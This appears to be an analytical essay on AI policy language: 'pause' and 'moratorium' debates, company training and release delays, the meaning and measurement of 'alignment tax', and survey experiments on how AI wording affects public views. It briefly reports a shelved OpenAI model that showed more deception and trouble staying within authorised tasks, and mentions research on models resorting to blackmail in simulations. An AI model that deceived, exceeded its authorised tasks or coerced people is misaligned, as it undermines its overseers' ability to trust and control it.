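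The House passed the bill in May 2025. In the Senate, Ted Cruz linked the clause to federal broadband money. In late June he and Marsha Blackburn, a fellow Republican who had objected to the clause, agreed on a five-year version that exempted laws on matters such as child safety and used the term "temporary pause". Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later, and on 1 July the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. The clause failed despite the milder name, but the vote is very weak evidence about the name's effect because the length and the exceptions changed too.

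Supporters then relied more on "preemption", the legal term for federal law overriding state law. In late 2025 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* covered a revived push for it. An attempt to attach preemption to the annual defence bill failed. In December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though the order could not cancel those laws by itself. The federal bills of 2026, such as the FRONTIER Act, offered a different bargain, in which states would lose some power over frontier AI but developers would have federal duties.

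"Pause" and "moratorium" sound milder than "ban" because they imply that the activity will resume. This made them useful both to safety campaigners, who applied them to AI training, and to AI companies' allies, who applied them to regulation.

### Halts under other names

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

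So a company can halt a release without first winning an argument about the word "pause". The model failed to meet OpenAI's standard, and the company did not release it. The decision came about two weeks after Sam Altman publicly agreed that the industry should slow down, so the wider debate may have made it easier, but the test results are enough to explain it. The halt was also small, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November and no other company had to stop. The 2023 letter asked for something much harder, because each lab would have had to trust its competitors to stop as well.

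Anthropic provided a second case on 30 November, when Dario Amodei wrote in an essay that the company had "delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

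News outlets differed over whether to use "delay" or "pause". *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) kept to "delay". *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) applied "pause" to releases.

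Whether a company stopped training or release matters more than whether the stop is called a "pause" or a "delay". Someone could still steal a model that has been trained but not released, or it could cause harm inside the company. Anthropic's 2023 policy therefore treated the risks of having a model separately from the risks of releasing it. A reader who saw only a headline about releases could easily have missed that Anthropic had also put off training.

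Anthropic made this decision nine months after it dropped its promise to pause, so it evidently did not need the promise to stop for a while. But a delay that a company chooses, and can end when it likes, costs it much less than one that must last until its safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's shares rose on the news. Amodei also wants the US government to have the power to halt advanced AI development temporarily, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic delays its next AI model* (2026). Such a halt would resemble the government moratorium that the 2023 letter proposed as a fallback.

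### Should advocates say "pause"?

People who want stricter control of AI disagree about whether to ask for a pause. Some object to the policy itself, and a better name would not address their objection. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023) that safety researchers need advanced models to study, and that progress could jump when the pause ended.

Others supported a conditional halt but thought a general call for one was the wrong way to get it. In the October 2023 essay *RSPs are pauses done right*, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, argued that responsible scaling policies (RSPs) stating in advance when a developer must stop, and what would let it continue, were a more realistic route to a pause, especially if governments later made them binding. Anthropic badly weakened this argument in February 2026 when it rewrote its policy and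 removed the general rule for stopping, though the document is still called a Responsible Scaling Policy.

Campaigners such as the group PauseAI have some good reasons to use the word "pause". A general halt is easy to explain, outsiders can judge fairly easily whether companies have complied, and demanding one can make audits or licences look moderate by comparison. But the word also raises the question of whether China would stop too, and it may put off people who would support "regulation". Surveys tend to find majorities for both, with somewhat more support for regulation.

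The disagreement depends partly on what advocates would accept as success. "Regulation" can mean a licence to train a model or a duty to publish a document about it, and a legislator can satisfy voters who asked for regulation by passing only the second. Advocates who want a halt may find that support for "regulation" disappears once people learn what the policy involves, while those who want audits and incident reports soon could needlessly drive away useful allies by asking for a pause. "Pause" is not very precise either, since a company could claim to have paused by postponing a single model for six weeks.

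### Why the 2023 proposal failed

The available evidence cannot show whether the word "pause" hurt the 2023 proposal. Other features of the letter may also have affected the response, including its six-month minimum, its undefined threshold, its demand that every key lab take part, and the presence of a future competitor among its signatories. Nobody published an otherwise identical letter that called the halt something else. The labs' internal discussions are mostly private, and their public explanations may have left out commercial reasons.

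Competition alone could have kept labs from pausing in spring 2023. The pause had to include all key actors, so any one of them could block it, and a lab that stopped by itself would have fallen behind. Anthropic gave this reason in 2026 for abandoning a much narrower promise, but that is one company's explanation from three years later. Some labs may instead have kept going because they believed the next models would be safe.

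To impose a moratorium, American officials would also have needed a legal definition of the models whose training had to stop. They had none until Biden's order set a placeholder threshold of 10²⁶ operations, seven months after the letter.

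## "Alignment tax" in research papers and policy

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve the model's alignment. AI safety researchers would call that part of the delay an alignment tax. The term originally meant anything given up for the sake of alignment, but in most technical papers it now means a drop in test scores.

### From the cost of building to a drop in scores

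The idea of an alignment tax is slightly older than the phrase. In February 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, published an article called "Aligning an AGI adds significant development time". The earliest use of the phrase that Wiktionary cites is from an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea. Christiano described a possible tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent. He defined the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

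The *alignment tax* entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum where many of these researchers write, uses the term in this broad sense and describes the range of possible costs. At one extreme, alignment costs nothing, so nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system. At the other, aligning a system destroys all its performance.

Two papers from AI companies then measured the tax. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) tested Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters with and without a 4,600-word prompt containing 14 invented conversations with a well-behaved assistant. With the prompt, small models did worse on language and coding tests, presumably because it confused them, while the largest did about as well or slightly better. Two of the researchers had written the prompt without much planning, so developing it also took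 very little effort.

Three months later, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on people's ratings of its answers. InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The researchers called this "an example of an 'alignment tax'". They greatly reduced the losses by mixing in some of the original kind of training, and people liked the answers just as much.

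By calling the losses an example, Ouyang and colleagues left room for other costs, such as hiring 40 contractors to write and rate answers. Later technical papers often define the tax as the loss itself. *SAVeR²* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models to be safe, does so in a formula:

safety tax = reasoning score before safety training − reasoning score after it, or zero if the score did not fall

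"Safety tax" is a common variant. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) used it to mean the marginal cost of deploying an aligned system instead of an equivalent unaligned one, and credited the phrase to Christiano, although Wiktionary quotes him as saying "alignment tax". Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, introduced the phrase as their name for a loss of reasoning ability, but it was already at least two years old and had been used more broadly.

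### The difference between two models

Under either meaning, a tax is a difference between two systems, so it depends on which two someone compares and on what task. Suppose a developer tests a model before and after alignment training:

| Test (out of 100) | Before | After | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks solved | 80 | 76 | 4 |
| Instructions followed | 40 | 85 | −45 |

The tax on coding is 4 points, or 5 percent of the original score. The tax on following instructions is negative, because the model improved. A customer who cares about both would be worse off overall only if coding made up more than about 92 percent of what mattered to them. The *SAVeR²* formula, applied to each test, would give a tax of 4 on coding and 0 on instructions, because it counts losses but not gains. Adding up such figures could therefore never show a net gain from alignment.

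Points on a test are also hard to turn into money. Jan Leike, who was leading alignment work at OpenAI, suggested a better unit in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, which he wrote soon after ChatGPT came out. He asked how much more compute the aligned model would need, when answering, to match the unaligned one. If the model in the table got back to 80 by attempting every task twice and keeping the better answer, the tax would be 100 percent. If it needed four attempts, but only on one task in ten, the tax would be 30 percent. (Leike's figure for that case is 40 percent, which wrongly includes the first attempt that the model would have made anyway.)

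Leike called this a performance tax and separated it from two others, a development tax and a time-to-deployment tax. The development tax covers researchers, compute and paid human feedback. He guessed that developing InstructGPT had cost roughly 5 to 20 percent as much as developing GPT-3. Most of that cost did not depend on model size, so the percentage could shrink as models became more expensive. Aligning GPT-3 took OpenAI about nine months, and by the time Leike wrote, the company could produce a fairly good model in three. He warned that these savings might not last, because developers would need new methods once models did work that people struggle to check.

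### Costs, gains and a disputed correction

Recent measurements disagree, even for similar models. According to Huang and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues had earlier reported that training reasoning models on SafeChain, a set of safe answers with the reasoning written out, made them safer and raised some of their reasoning scores. Huang and colleagues trained models on SafeChain and on a set of plain refusals, and found that either dataset could make reasoning worse. The conflict is limited, since Jiang and colleagues claimed gains on only some tests.

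*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in Huang's experiment the larger gain in safety came with the larger loss of ability. The survey defines the safety tax by saying that safety training "will inevitably sacrifice" general performance. I think "inevitably" is a mistake, because it makes the loss part of the definition, when whether a method reduces general performance is a question for experiments.

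Other teams have tried to reduce the tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes several attempts, such as freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning during safety training, or using examples with shorter reasoning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds synthetic text to the data a model first learns from, so that part of the alignment work happens earlier. This improved alignment with only a marginal effect on general capabilities. The paper also counts how hard a technique is to implement as part of its tax, which restores some of the term's older meaning.

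*Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) makes the boldest claim, arguing that the tax is a design choice and partly an artefact of how people plot the data. Across five families of models, scores on different abilities seemed to move in opposite directions, but they moved together once divided by each model's width (roughly, how many numbers it uses to represent a token). In the Pythia family, the correlation went from −0.99 to +0.96.

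That correction is weak evidence, because dividing two scores by the same growing number can produce this result by itself. Suppose a narrow model scores 30 on one test and 50 on another, and a model four times as wide scores 40 on both. The first score rises with width and the second falls, but after dividing by relative width, both fall to 10. The comparison is also between models of different sizes, whereas the usual question is what happens to one model when its developer aligns it.

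### Kimi K3.1 Pro and an unwanted ability

In October 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model whose weights it planned to publish. The company had removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks. Baptista (2026) reported in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* that the released model scored 81 percent on Moonshot's test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version trained with that material scored 90.5 percent.

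Moonshot made the cuts to lower the model's hacking ability, so the 9.5-point drop is the intended result rather than an alignment tax. The company said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". By Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 percent on the same test (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The uncut Kimi would have beaten that model and the released one did not, so on this measure Moonshot got what it wanted.

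Even if the cuts were right overall, they hurt people who had a good use for the lost ability. A hospital's security team looks for the same flaws as a criminal, and Moonshot itself argues that open models help organisations check old software that gets little attention.

A loss of ordinary programming skill would be a clearer tax, since nobody wanted that. Moonshot said it had kept general coding skills. On its own test of long coding projects, described in Kimi's launch post, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2 percent and its predecessor K3 scored 55.95 percent. The higher score doesn't rule out a loss, because K3.1 Pro also had much more training. Comparing the coding scores of the cut and uncut versions would be more informative.

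The choice of baseline matters for hacking too. K3 scored 33.3 percent on the hacking test, so the released model was far better at hacking than the one it replaced. A critic of Moonshot could therefore accurately say that the company more than doubled the hacking ability of its open models, and a supporter could just as accurately say that it gave up a tenth of the hacking ability it might have released.

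### What "tax" takes for granted

A tax is a deduction from something a person already has, so the term "alignment tax" implies that the unaligned model is the normal product and that safety takes something away from it. In the coding example, the same scores could also be described as a 4-point gain for a developer who skips alignment and leaves other people to bear the risk. The two descriptions are close to an equivalence framing, since the scores are identical, but the second makes the unaligned model the one that needs justifying.

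Some results fit the reversed description, in which safety is given up to gain ability. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* reviews a study by Li and colleagues, which found that training a model on reasoning examples can severely damage its safety. Yet *Mitigating Safety Tax* also discusses this finding under the heading "Safety tax".

For chatbots, the unaligned baseline was hardly a product, because a pretrained model continues text and may not try to answer a question. In the InstructGPT work, people preferred the answers of an aligned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Leike concluded that for most uses alignment had a strongly negative performance tax, because it made models much easier to use.

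Kornai and colleagues, quoted in Wiktionary, went further in 2023 and promised a "safety dividend" from systems that would become safer as they became more rational. LessWrong's entry also lists a September 2024 post titled "The case for a negative alignment tax". If these writers are right, "tax" is a poor name, and it could discourage developers from doing something that would leave them better off.

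I think this argument works for only some of what people call alignment. Askell and colleagues defined an aligned model as helpful, honest and harmless, and acknowledged that these aims can conflict. Training a model to be helpful makes customers happier, but training it to refuse dangerous requests may not, especially if it also refuses harmless ones. Leike noted that the preference for InstructGPT did not account for content restrictions. He also gave the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted, though the products differed in other ways. A large gain from helpfulness can hide a smaller loss from refusals when a single figure combines them.

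The best reason to keep the term "alignment tax" is that it draws attention to the alignment work that competition gives companies a commercial reason to skip. Ouyang and colleagues wanted to avoid a tax because it would encourage people to use more capable but unaligned models. Leike thought that even a 10 percent performance tax might be prohibitive, since customers can easily switch to another company's model. If alignment were always profitable, companies would do all of it anyway, and there would be little left for policy to do.

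The word has also shaped how people describe the remedies. Christiano distinguished persuading or enabling developers to pay the tax from reducing it through research. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) made a low tax a condition for a useful alignment method, among others. That alone does not show that the word changed what anyone chose to study.

A developer also doesn't have to pay the same safety tax on every task. *can the safety tax be highly concentrated*, an EA Forum post, proposes reserving expensive, very safe systems for the tasks that could lead to catastrophe, which are less than 1 percent of the total. If such a system cost 20 times as much to run and handled 1 percent of tasks of equal size, total running costs would rise by 19 percent, compared with 1,900 percent if it handled everything. But somebody would have to identify the dangerous tasks beforehand.

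An alignment tax can also be temporary. Another post, *safety tax functions*, lets the rate vary with how capable a technology is. The rate could stay constant, so that developers always bear the tax, or it could fall to zero above a certain level of capability, which would mean researchers had in effect solved the problem. The everyday sense of "tax" suggests a constant rate, which may make a lasting solution seem less likely than it is.

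### Burden, compliance cost and innovation

Policy documents have hardly taken up the term. Neither "alignment tax" nor "safety tax" appears in the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53, Governor Newsom's veto message on SB 1047 or the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Four documents are a small sample, and some of the more than 10,000 public comments on the Action Plan may well use one of the phrases. But if the term had influenced legislation much, it should appear in at least one of these prominent texts.

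Officials and companies express a related worry in older words. The AI Act requires the European Commission to keep assessing "compliance costs" for small companies. Newsom warned that SB 1047 risked "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public. The Action Plan would steer federal AI money away from states with "burdensome AI regulations". OpenAI's proposals for that plan complained of "overly burdensome state laws". President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws called for a "minimally burdensome" national framework.

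These words differ slightly in meaning from "alignment tax". A burden or compliance cost comes from a law, whereas an alignment tax comes from making the model behave as intended, whether or not a law requires it. A company that pays lawyers to reformat a safety document for California has a compliance cost but no alignment tax. Anthropic's six-week delay was an alignment tax but not a compliance cost, since no law required it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a model of competition to build AGI, mixes the two vocabularies when it describes the alignment tax as a "computational and temporal burden".

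The two vocabularies suggest different remedies. If the problem is a burden that the law creates, the obvious response is less law. If the problem is that careful companies bear a cost that careless ones avoid, a rule that imposes the cost on everyone could help the careful ones. Leike made this point when he wrote that companies in a highly competitive market can't afford large alignment taxes unless someone enforces universal standards. A legislator who hears only about burdens may never come across this argument for regulation, although "level playing field" expresses it well enough without jargon.

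The term has probably stayed within research partly because of the literal meaning of "tax". LessWrong's entry warns that the term can mislead, since the cost is often not financial, and a member of Congress who heard "safety tax" might reasonably expect a bill to raise revenue. Even economists who study AI safety use the word literally. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the researcher Wioletta Dziuda says that "the answer isn't always to tax or restrict resources", referring to government measures that limit what developers can use.

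*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* comes closest to connecting the two meanings. It models what happens when the government changes the price of compute for developers who divide their spending between performance and safety. A higher price can reduce risk if developers respond by cutting performance more than safety. When developers disagree strongly about how costly safety is, a subsidy does more good if it goes to one who thinks safety is expensive. A government could tax or subsidise compute without using the phrase "safety tax".

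## Experiments that change only the word

Calling a drop in test scores a "tax" may make safety sound like a loss, but documents cannot show whether readers take it that way. A survey experiment can test this by giving people texts that describe the same system and differ only in a word or in style. Researchers assign the texts at random, so the groups are alike on average in age, politics and knowledge of AI. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording is the cause.

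Experiments that change only the word are the cleanest test of vocabulary. A headline about existential risk gives readers a reason to worry as well as the term itself, and polls that word a question differently have often asked different people at different times. Even in these experiments, though, the versions of a text are not always equivalent. "AI" and "statistical model" can refer to the same software, but a reader who sees "statistical model" may reasonably picture something else.

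Shank, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Software Program, Bot, or Artificial Intelligence?*, had 59 Americans rate 25 technology terms from −4 (bad) to 4 (good). "A laptop" averaged 2.1, and "a bot", at −0.4, was the only term below zero. But everyone rated every term, and a laptop is a different thing from a bot, so these ratings don't show how people react when the same system gets a new name.

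### Ten names for one system

*Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments on names for software that makes or supports decisions. In the first, 397 people, mostly from the UK, each rated one of ten terms on five-point scales, with no description of the system.

The choice of term affected familiarity most, accounting for 44 percent of the variation in people's answers. "Computer" averaged 4.34 for familiarity, "artificial intelligence" 2.98 and "sophisticated statistical model" 2.29. The term also accounted for 36 percent of the variation in how easily people could picture the system, and for some of the variation in how capable (18 percent), controllable (14 percent), human-like (14 percent) and complex (11 percent) it seemed. Some of this is unsurprising, since computers are more familiar than statistical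 models. The results for control are more relevant to AI safety. People thought "artificial intelligence" less controllable than a "computer program" (3.52 against 3.91) and more like a human (2.39 against 1.76).

The term made no detectable difference when people compared the system with a human on thirteen tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness. After adjustment for interest in technology, ratings for every other term were within 0.14 points of those for "artificial intelligence", while ratings for different tasks differed by up to 1.8 points. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison led people to treat every term as "not a human".

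In the second experiment, 622 people read a few sentences about a worker called Chris. In one version, a system assigned him a machine part to check in a factory. In the other, it evaluated his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. The story called the decision-maker by one of six technical terms or "a manager". These are the average ratings, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Decision-maker | Fairness of evaluation | Trust in evaluation | Fairness of assignment | Trust in assignment |
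|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.80 | 4.61 | 5.96 | 5.38 |
| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 2.48 | 5.62 | 4.94 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 2.66 | 5.91 | 5.28 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 3.04 | 5.67 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 2.77 | 5.89 | 4.86 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 3.06 | 5.73 | 4.73 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 3.67 | 5.56 | 4.60 |

When the system evaluated Chris, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "sophisticated statistical model" raised fairness ratings by about one point and trust ratings by 1.2, which are large effects for a change of name. But "sophisticated statistical model" had the lowest ratings of all the terms when the system only assigned him work, so its advantage depended on the task. The task also mattered more than the name. With "artificial intelligence" in both stories, fairness ratings were 2.6 points higher when the system assigned work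 than when it evaluated it.

Participants also answered seven questions about procedural justice, such as whether the process was free of bias and whether Chris could appeal. The choice among the six technical terms made no detectable difference to these answers. This exception is notable because a law on automated decisions would cover issues such as bias and appeals.

The Chris stories came from an earlier study by Lee, which used the word "algorithm" and found no clear difference in trust between an algorithm and a manager when the task was assigning work. Langer and colleagues got the same result with "computer program" and "robot", but with the other four terms people trusted the system less than the manager. They conclude that the choice of term could determine whether a study seems to confirm an earlier one. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because "algorithm" was one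 of those four terms, so a change of term cannot explain why they did not reproduce Lee's result with it. Also, with about 45 people in each group, the gap between "robot" and the manager (0.24 points) is too close to the gap for "artificial intelligence" (0.44) to show that the two terms differ.

### Which products count as "AI"

A term can also change what people think a policy applies to. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,000 Americans and showed each one of four terms: "artificial intelligence (AI)", "automation", "machine learning" or "robotics". Without defining the term, they then asked which of ten products used that technology. All ten used AI or machine learning.

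In the Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter of the survey report, majorities of the people asked about "AI" thought that virtual assistants (63 percent) and driverless cars (56 percent) used it, but most did not pick Google Search, Google Translate or Netflix recommendations. According to the Center's *Appendix C*, the term made a detectable difference for all ten products except social robots. On average, people who saw "automation" picked about one more product than those who saw "AI", and people who saw "robotics" picked about half a product fewer.

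Courts often read legal terms by their ordinary meaning, so this kind of difference could matter if a statute used one of these words without defining it. Most readers would think a law on "automation" covers more products than a law on "AI". The frontier laws avoid this problem by defining their terms. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and far more people would probably recognise everyday uses of AI now.

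Zhang and Dafoe's survey included a second word test, closer to a policy question. Respondents read a statement that "AI", "robots" or "AI and robots" require careful management. More than eight in ten agreed, and the average answers for the three versions differed by less than a tenth of a point, which could easily be chance. "Careful management" is such a mild request that no term could have raised support much, but an off-putting term could still have lowered it.

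### Human-like descriptions

Many critics of AI vocabulary object more to sentences such as "the model thinks" than to the names of systems, because they fear such sentences will make people trust the software too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) tested this in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* with 954 people and eight pairs of invented products, such as two health apps or two self-driving vehicles. Each product had two pitches of fewer than 80 words, one in human-like language and one in plain language. For each pair, participants read the human-like pitch for one product and the plain pitch for the other, assigned at random, and then chose between the products.

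When asked which product they would trust for their own use, people chose the human-like description 2,544 times (51 percent) and the plain one 2,441 times (49 percent). If the choices were independent, sampling error would put the true share for the human-like description between about 49.6 and 52.4 percent, so any overall preference must be very small.

The exceptions were that people preferred human-like descriptions of personal assistants and recommendation systems (software that suggests what to buy or watch) and, in the first of two rounds, plain descriptions of drones. Inie and colleagues then swapped the kinds of human-like language between products, for instance replacing words about thinking with words about acting. People still preferred human-like descriptions of assistants but no longer preferred plain descriptions of drones. With so many comparisons, a few differences would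 look significant by chance, so only the result for assistants seems at all dependable.

The forced choice also limits what this experiment can show. Some participants wrote that they distrusted both products and picked the one that could do less damage. One said they would rather let AI transport goods than people. If human-like language made people more wary of AI in general, the effect could have gone unnoticed because participants still had to choose one of the two products.

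### Five reading packets

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, used much longer texts and asked about issues that policymakers argue over. The 815 Americans in the final sample, none with a background in computer science, each read one of five packets of seven or eight pages. Two packets were about large language models and two about recommendation systems. For each technology, the researchers edited the same published articles into a version with human-like language and a plain one.

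In the human-like version, the AI acted for itself and did things that people do. In the plain version, people used it as a tool, or it did something more mechanical. For example, one human-like packet read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the matching plain packet read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

Participants answered questions before and after reading, which gave thirteen outcomes. Three measured how much blame the user, the developer and the AI system deserve when something goes wrong. Six were about AI replacing doctors, teachers, other experts and human company, and a seventh combined those six. The other three were the risk of losing control of AI, the value of safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. Hou and colleagues compared how far answers changed in each group, which was sensible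 because the groups differed before reading anything. People given the human-like packet on language models started out more positive about AI's effect on society than people given the plain one.

The analysis used Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the results if there is an effect divided by their probability if there is none, or the inverse. For someone who initially thought the two equally likely, a factor of 8 in favour of no effect would mean odds of eight to one against an effect. By the paper's convention, a factor above 3 is moderate evidence, above 10 is strong, and between 1/3 and 3 is inconclusive.

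With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect of human-like language on twelve of the thirteen outcomes, with factors from about 4 to 9. It was inconclusive on the other outcome, whether AI will teach children as well as human teachers do. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes and was inconclusive on six. For recommendation systems alone, it favoured no effect on ten and was inconclusive on three.

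A null result like this would mean little if nothing could change people's answers in one session. The fifth packet was a check on that. It contained openly alarming articles, including a paper on catastrophic risks, a news story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and Anthropic's research on models that resorted to blackmail in simulations. After reading it, people took a darker view of AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (about 37). These factors measure how strong the evidence is, and the changes themselves were moderate. The table shows the average change in each group on three five-point scales:

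| Packet | Readers | Worry about losing control | Confidence in safety testing | AI's effect on society (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like | 175 | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plain | 162 | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like | 191 | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | 190 | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Alarming articles | 97 | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

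The two very large Bayes factors come from comparing the readers of the alarming packet with their own earlier answers. For safety testing this is a weak comparison, because the questions changed after the reading. But the other four groups answered the same questions as they did and became slightly more confident. Compared with those groups, the readers of the alarming packet ended up about half a point lower on both safety testing and AI's effect on society. That supports the paper's conclusion, but it can't show whether vocabulary had an effect, because the alarming packet differed in its facts and arguments as well as its words.

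The statements about losing control also changed between the two surveys, from ones that were easy to accept, such as that people may rely too much on AI, to more extreme ones, such as that people may be unable to switch it off. Agreement therefore fell in every group, but it fell about 0.37 points further among people who had read about recommendation systems than among those who had read about language models. The difference between human-like and plain language, with both technologies combined, was about 0.03 points, roughly a tenth as large.

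The experiment is good evidence against a large immediate effect of human-like language but much weaker evidence against a small one. To calculate a Bayes factor, researchers must specify how large they expect any effect to be. Hou and colleagues chose a typical effect of half a point on the five-point scales, which they called small but meaningful. Yet the alarming packet shifted its readers' answers by only 0.3 to 0.4 points. When the researchers halved the expected size, the number of outcomes that favoured no effect fell from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems. The rest became inconclusive, and none came to favour an effect.

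Hou and colleagues also tested whether people who read human-like language start to use it, creating a feedback loop. Participants described a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading, and a language model counted the human-like phrases. The evidence against any difference between the two styles was strong for the packets on language models (a factor of 18) but inconclusive for those on recommendation systems. The paper reports "strong evidence" that the alarming packet increased human-like phrases, but the factor was 2.7, which is inconclusive by the paper's own standard.

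### Why names mattered more than style

Langer and colleagues found effects of up to 1.2 points on a seven-point scale, while Inie and Hou found almost no effect. The most likely explanation is that readers use a name to work out what the object is. They picture different machines when they read "robot" and "statistical model", but the same chatbot when they read "the chatbot thinks" and "the chatbot processes".

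The amount of other information readers have probably matters too. In Langer's first experiment people were given only the term, and in the second only a few sentences about Chris. Langer and colleagues expected the effect to shrink if readers also learned, for example, that the system's predictions had been accurate in 95 percent of cases. Hou's readers had seven or eight pages. But length can't be the whole explanation, because Inie's pitches were short and their style still made no overall difference.

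The questions also differed. Langer's participants judged a system they had just heard of, while Hou's gave their opinions of AI in general, and three quarters of Hou's participants already used AI at least occasionally. An experiment that put Langer's labels into Hou's packets could separate these explanations, but none of these researchers ran one.

"Frontier model" and "pause" are names, so Langer's experiments are probably the better guide to their effects. If so, these terms should have the most influence where they appear with little explanation, as in a headline or a short poll question, and less in a bill, which defines them. This fits the view that a name matters little once people know what it refers to, although Langer's result for work evaluation shows that a brief description does not always cancel the name's effect.

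### What these experiments leave out

People may come to see a system differently without changing their views on policy. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports a related experiment with a large, representative sample of British adults, in which some participants learned from a label that AI had written an article about a policy proposal. They thought the article less accurate and were less interested in the policy, but their support for it did not change detectably. The label stated a fact about authorship, so the experiment did not test wording alone.

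Langer, Inie and Hou all recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Its users are not typical of the public. In Hou's sample, 61 percent were under 40, and 43 percent were Democrats compared with 26 percent Republicans. All three studies measured what people said rather than what they did, and nobody challenged the wording, as an opponent would in a political debate.

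The most serious gap in these experiments is that every participant met the wording in one sitting, whereas someone who follows the news may read about an AI "race" hundreds of times. With repetition, small effects could add up, or people could stop noticing the word. *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, 2025) collected more than 12,000 descriptions of AI from Americans over a year and found that they came to see it as 34 percent more human-like and 41 percent warmer. These impressions, together with the metaphors people chose, helped predict who trusted AI. But AI products also changed during that year, and people who already trusted AI may have chosen friendlier metaphors, so these findings cannot show that language was responsible.

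None of these experiments varied "frontier", "alignment tax" or "compute threshold". Researchers could easily test "frontier" by giving people the same summary of California's SB 53, with either "frontier model" or "large model" throughout, and asking whether they support the bill and which companies they think it covers. A test of "alignment tax" would need AI researchers as participants, because few other people use the term. They could read identical test scores, described either as a tax on the aligned model or as a gain from skipping alignment, and say which model they would release.

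## Experiments that change the message

Researchers have compared whole messages more often than single words. They give one group a text about extinction or lost jobs and another group a different text or none. These texts are emphasis frames, so researchers can't attribute a difference in the groups' answers to any single word.

In several of these experiments, participants answered questions about regulation, public spending or petitions, which is one advantage over most of the word experiments.

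### Does existential risk distract from present harms?

Critics such as O'Sullivan and Stilgoe think that concern about extreme future risks takes attention away from the people AI is harming now. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, takes long-term risks seriously but similarly argues that extreme positions on superintelligence undermine effective governance.

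*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses before collecting the data. One group read five news headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as an existential risk. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not tone.

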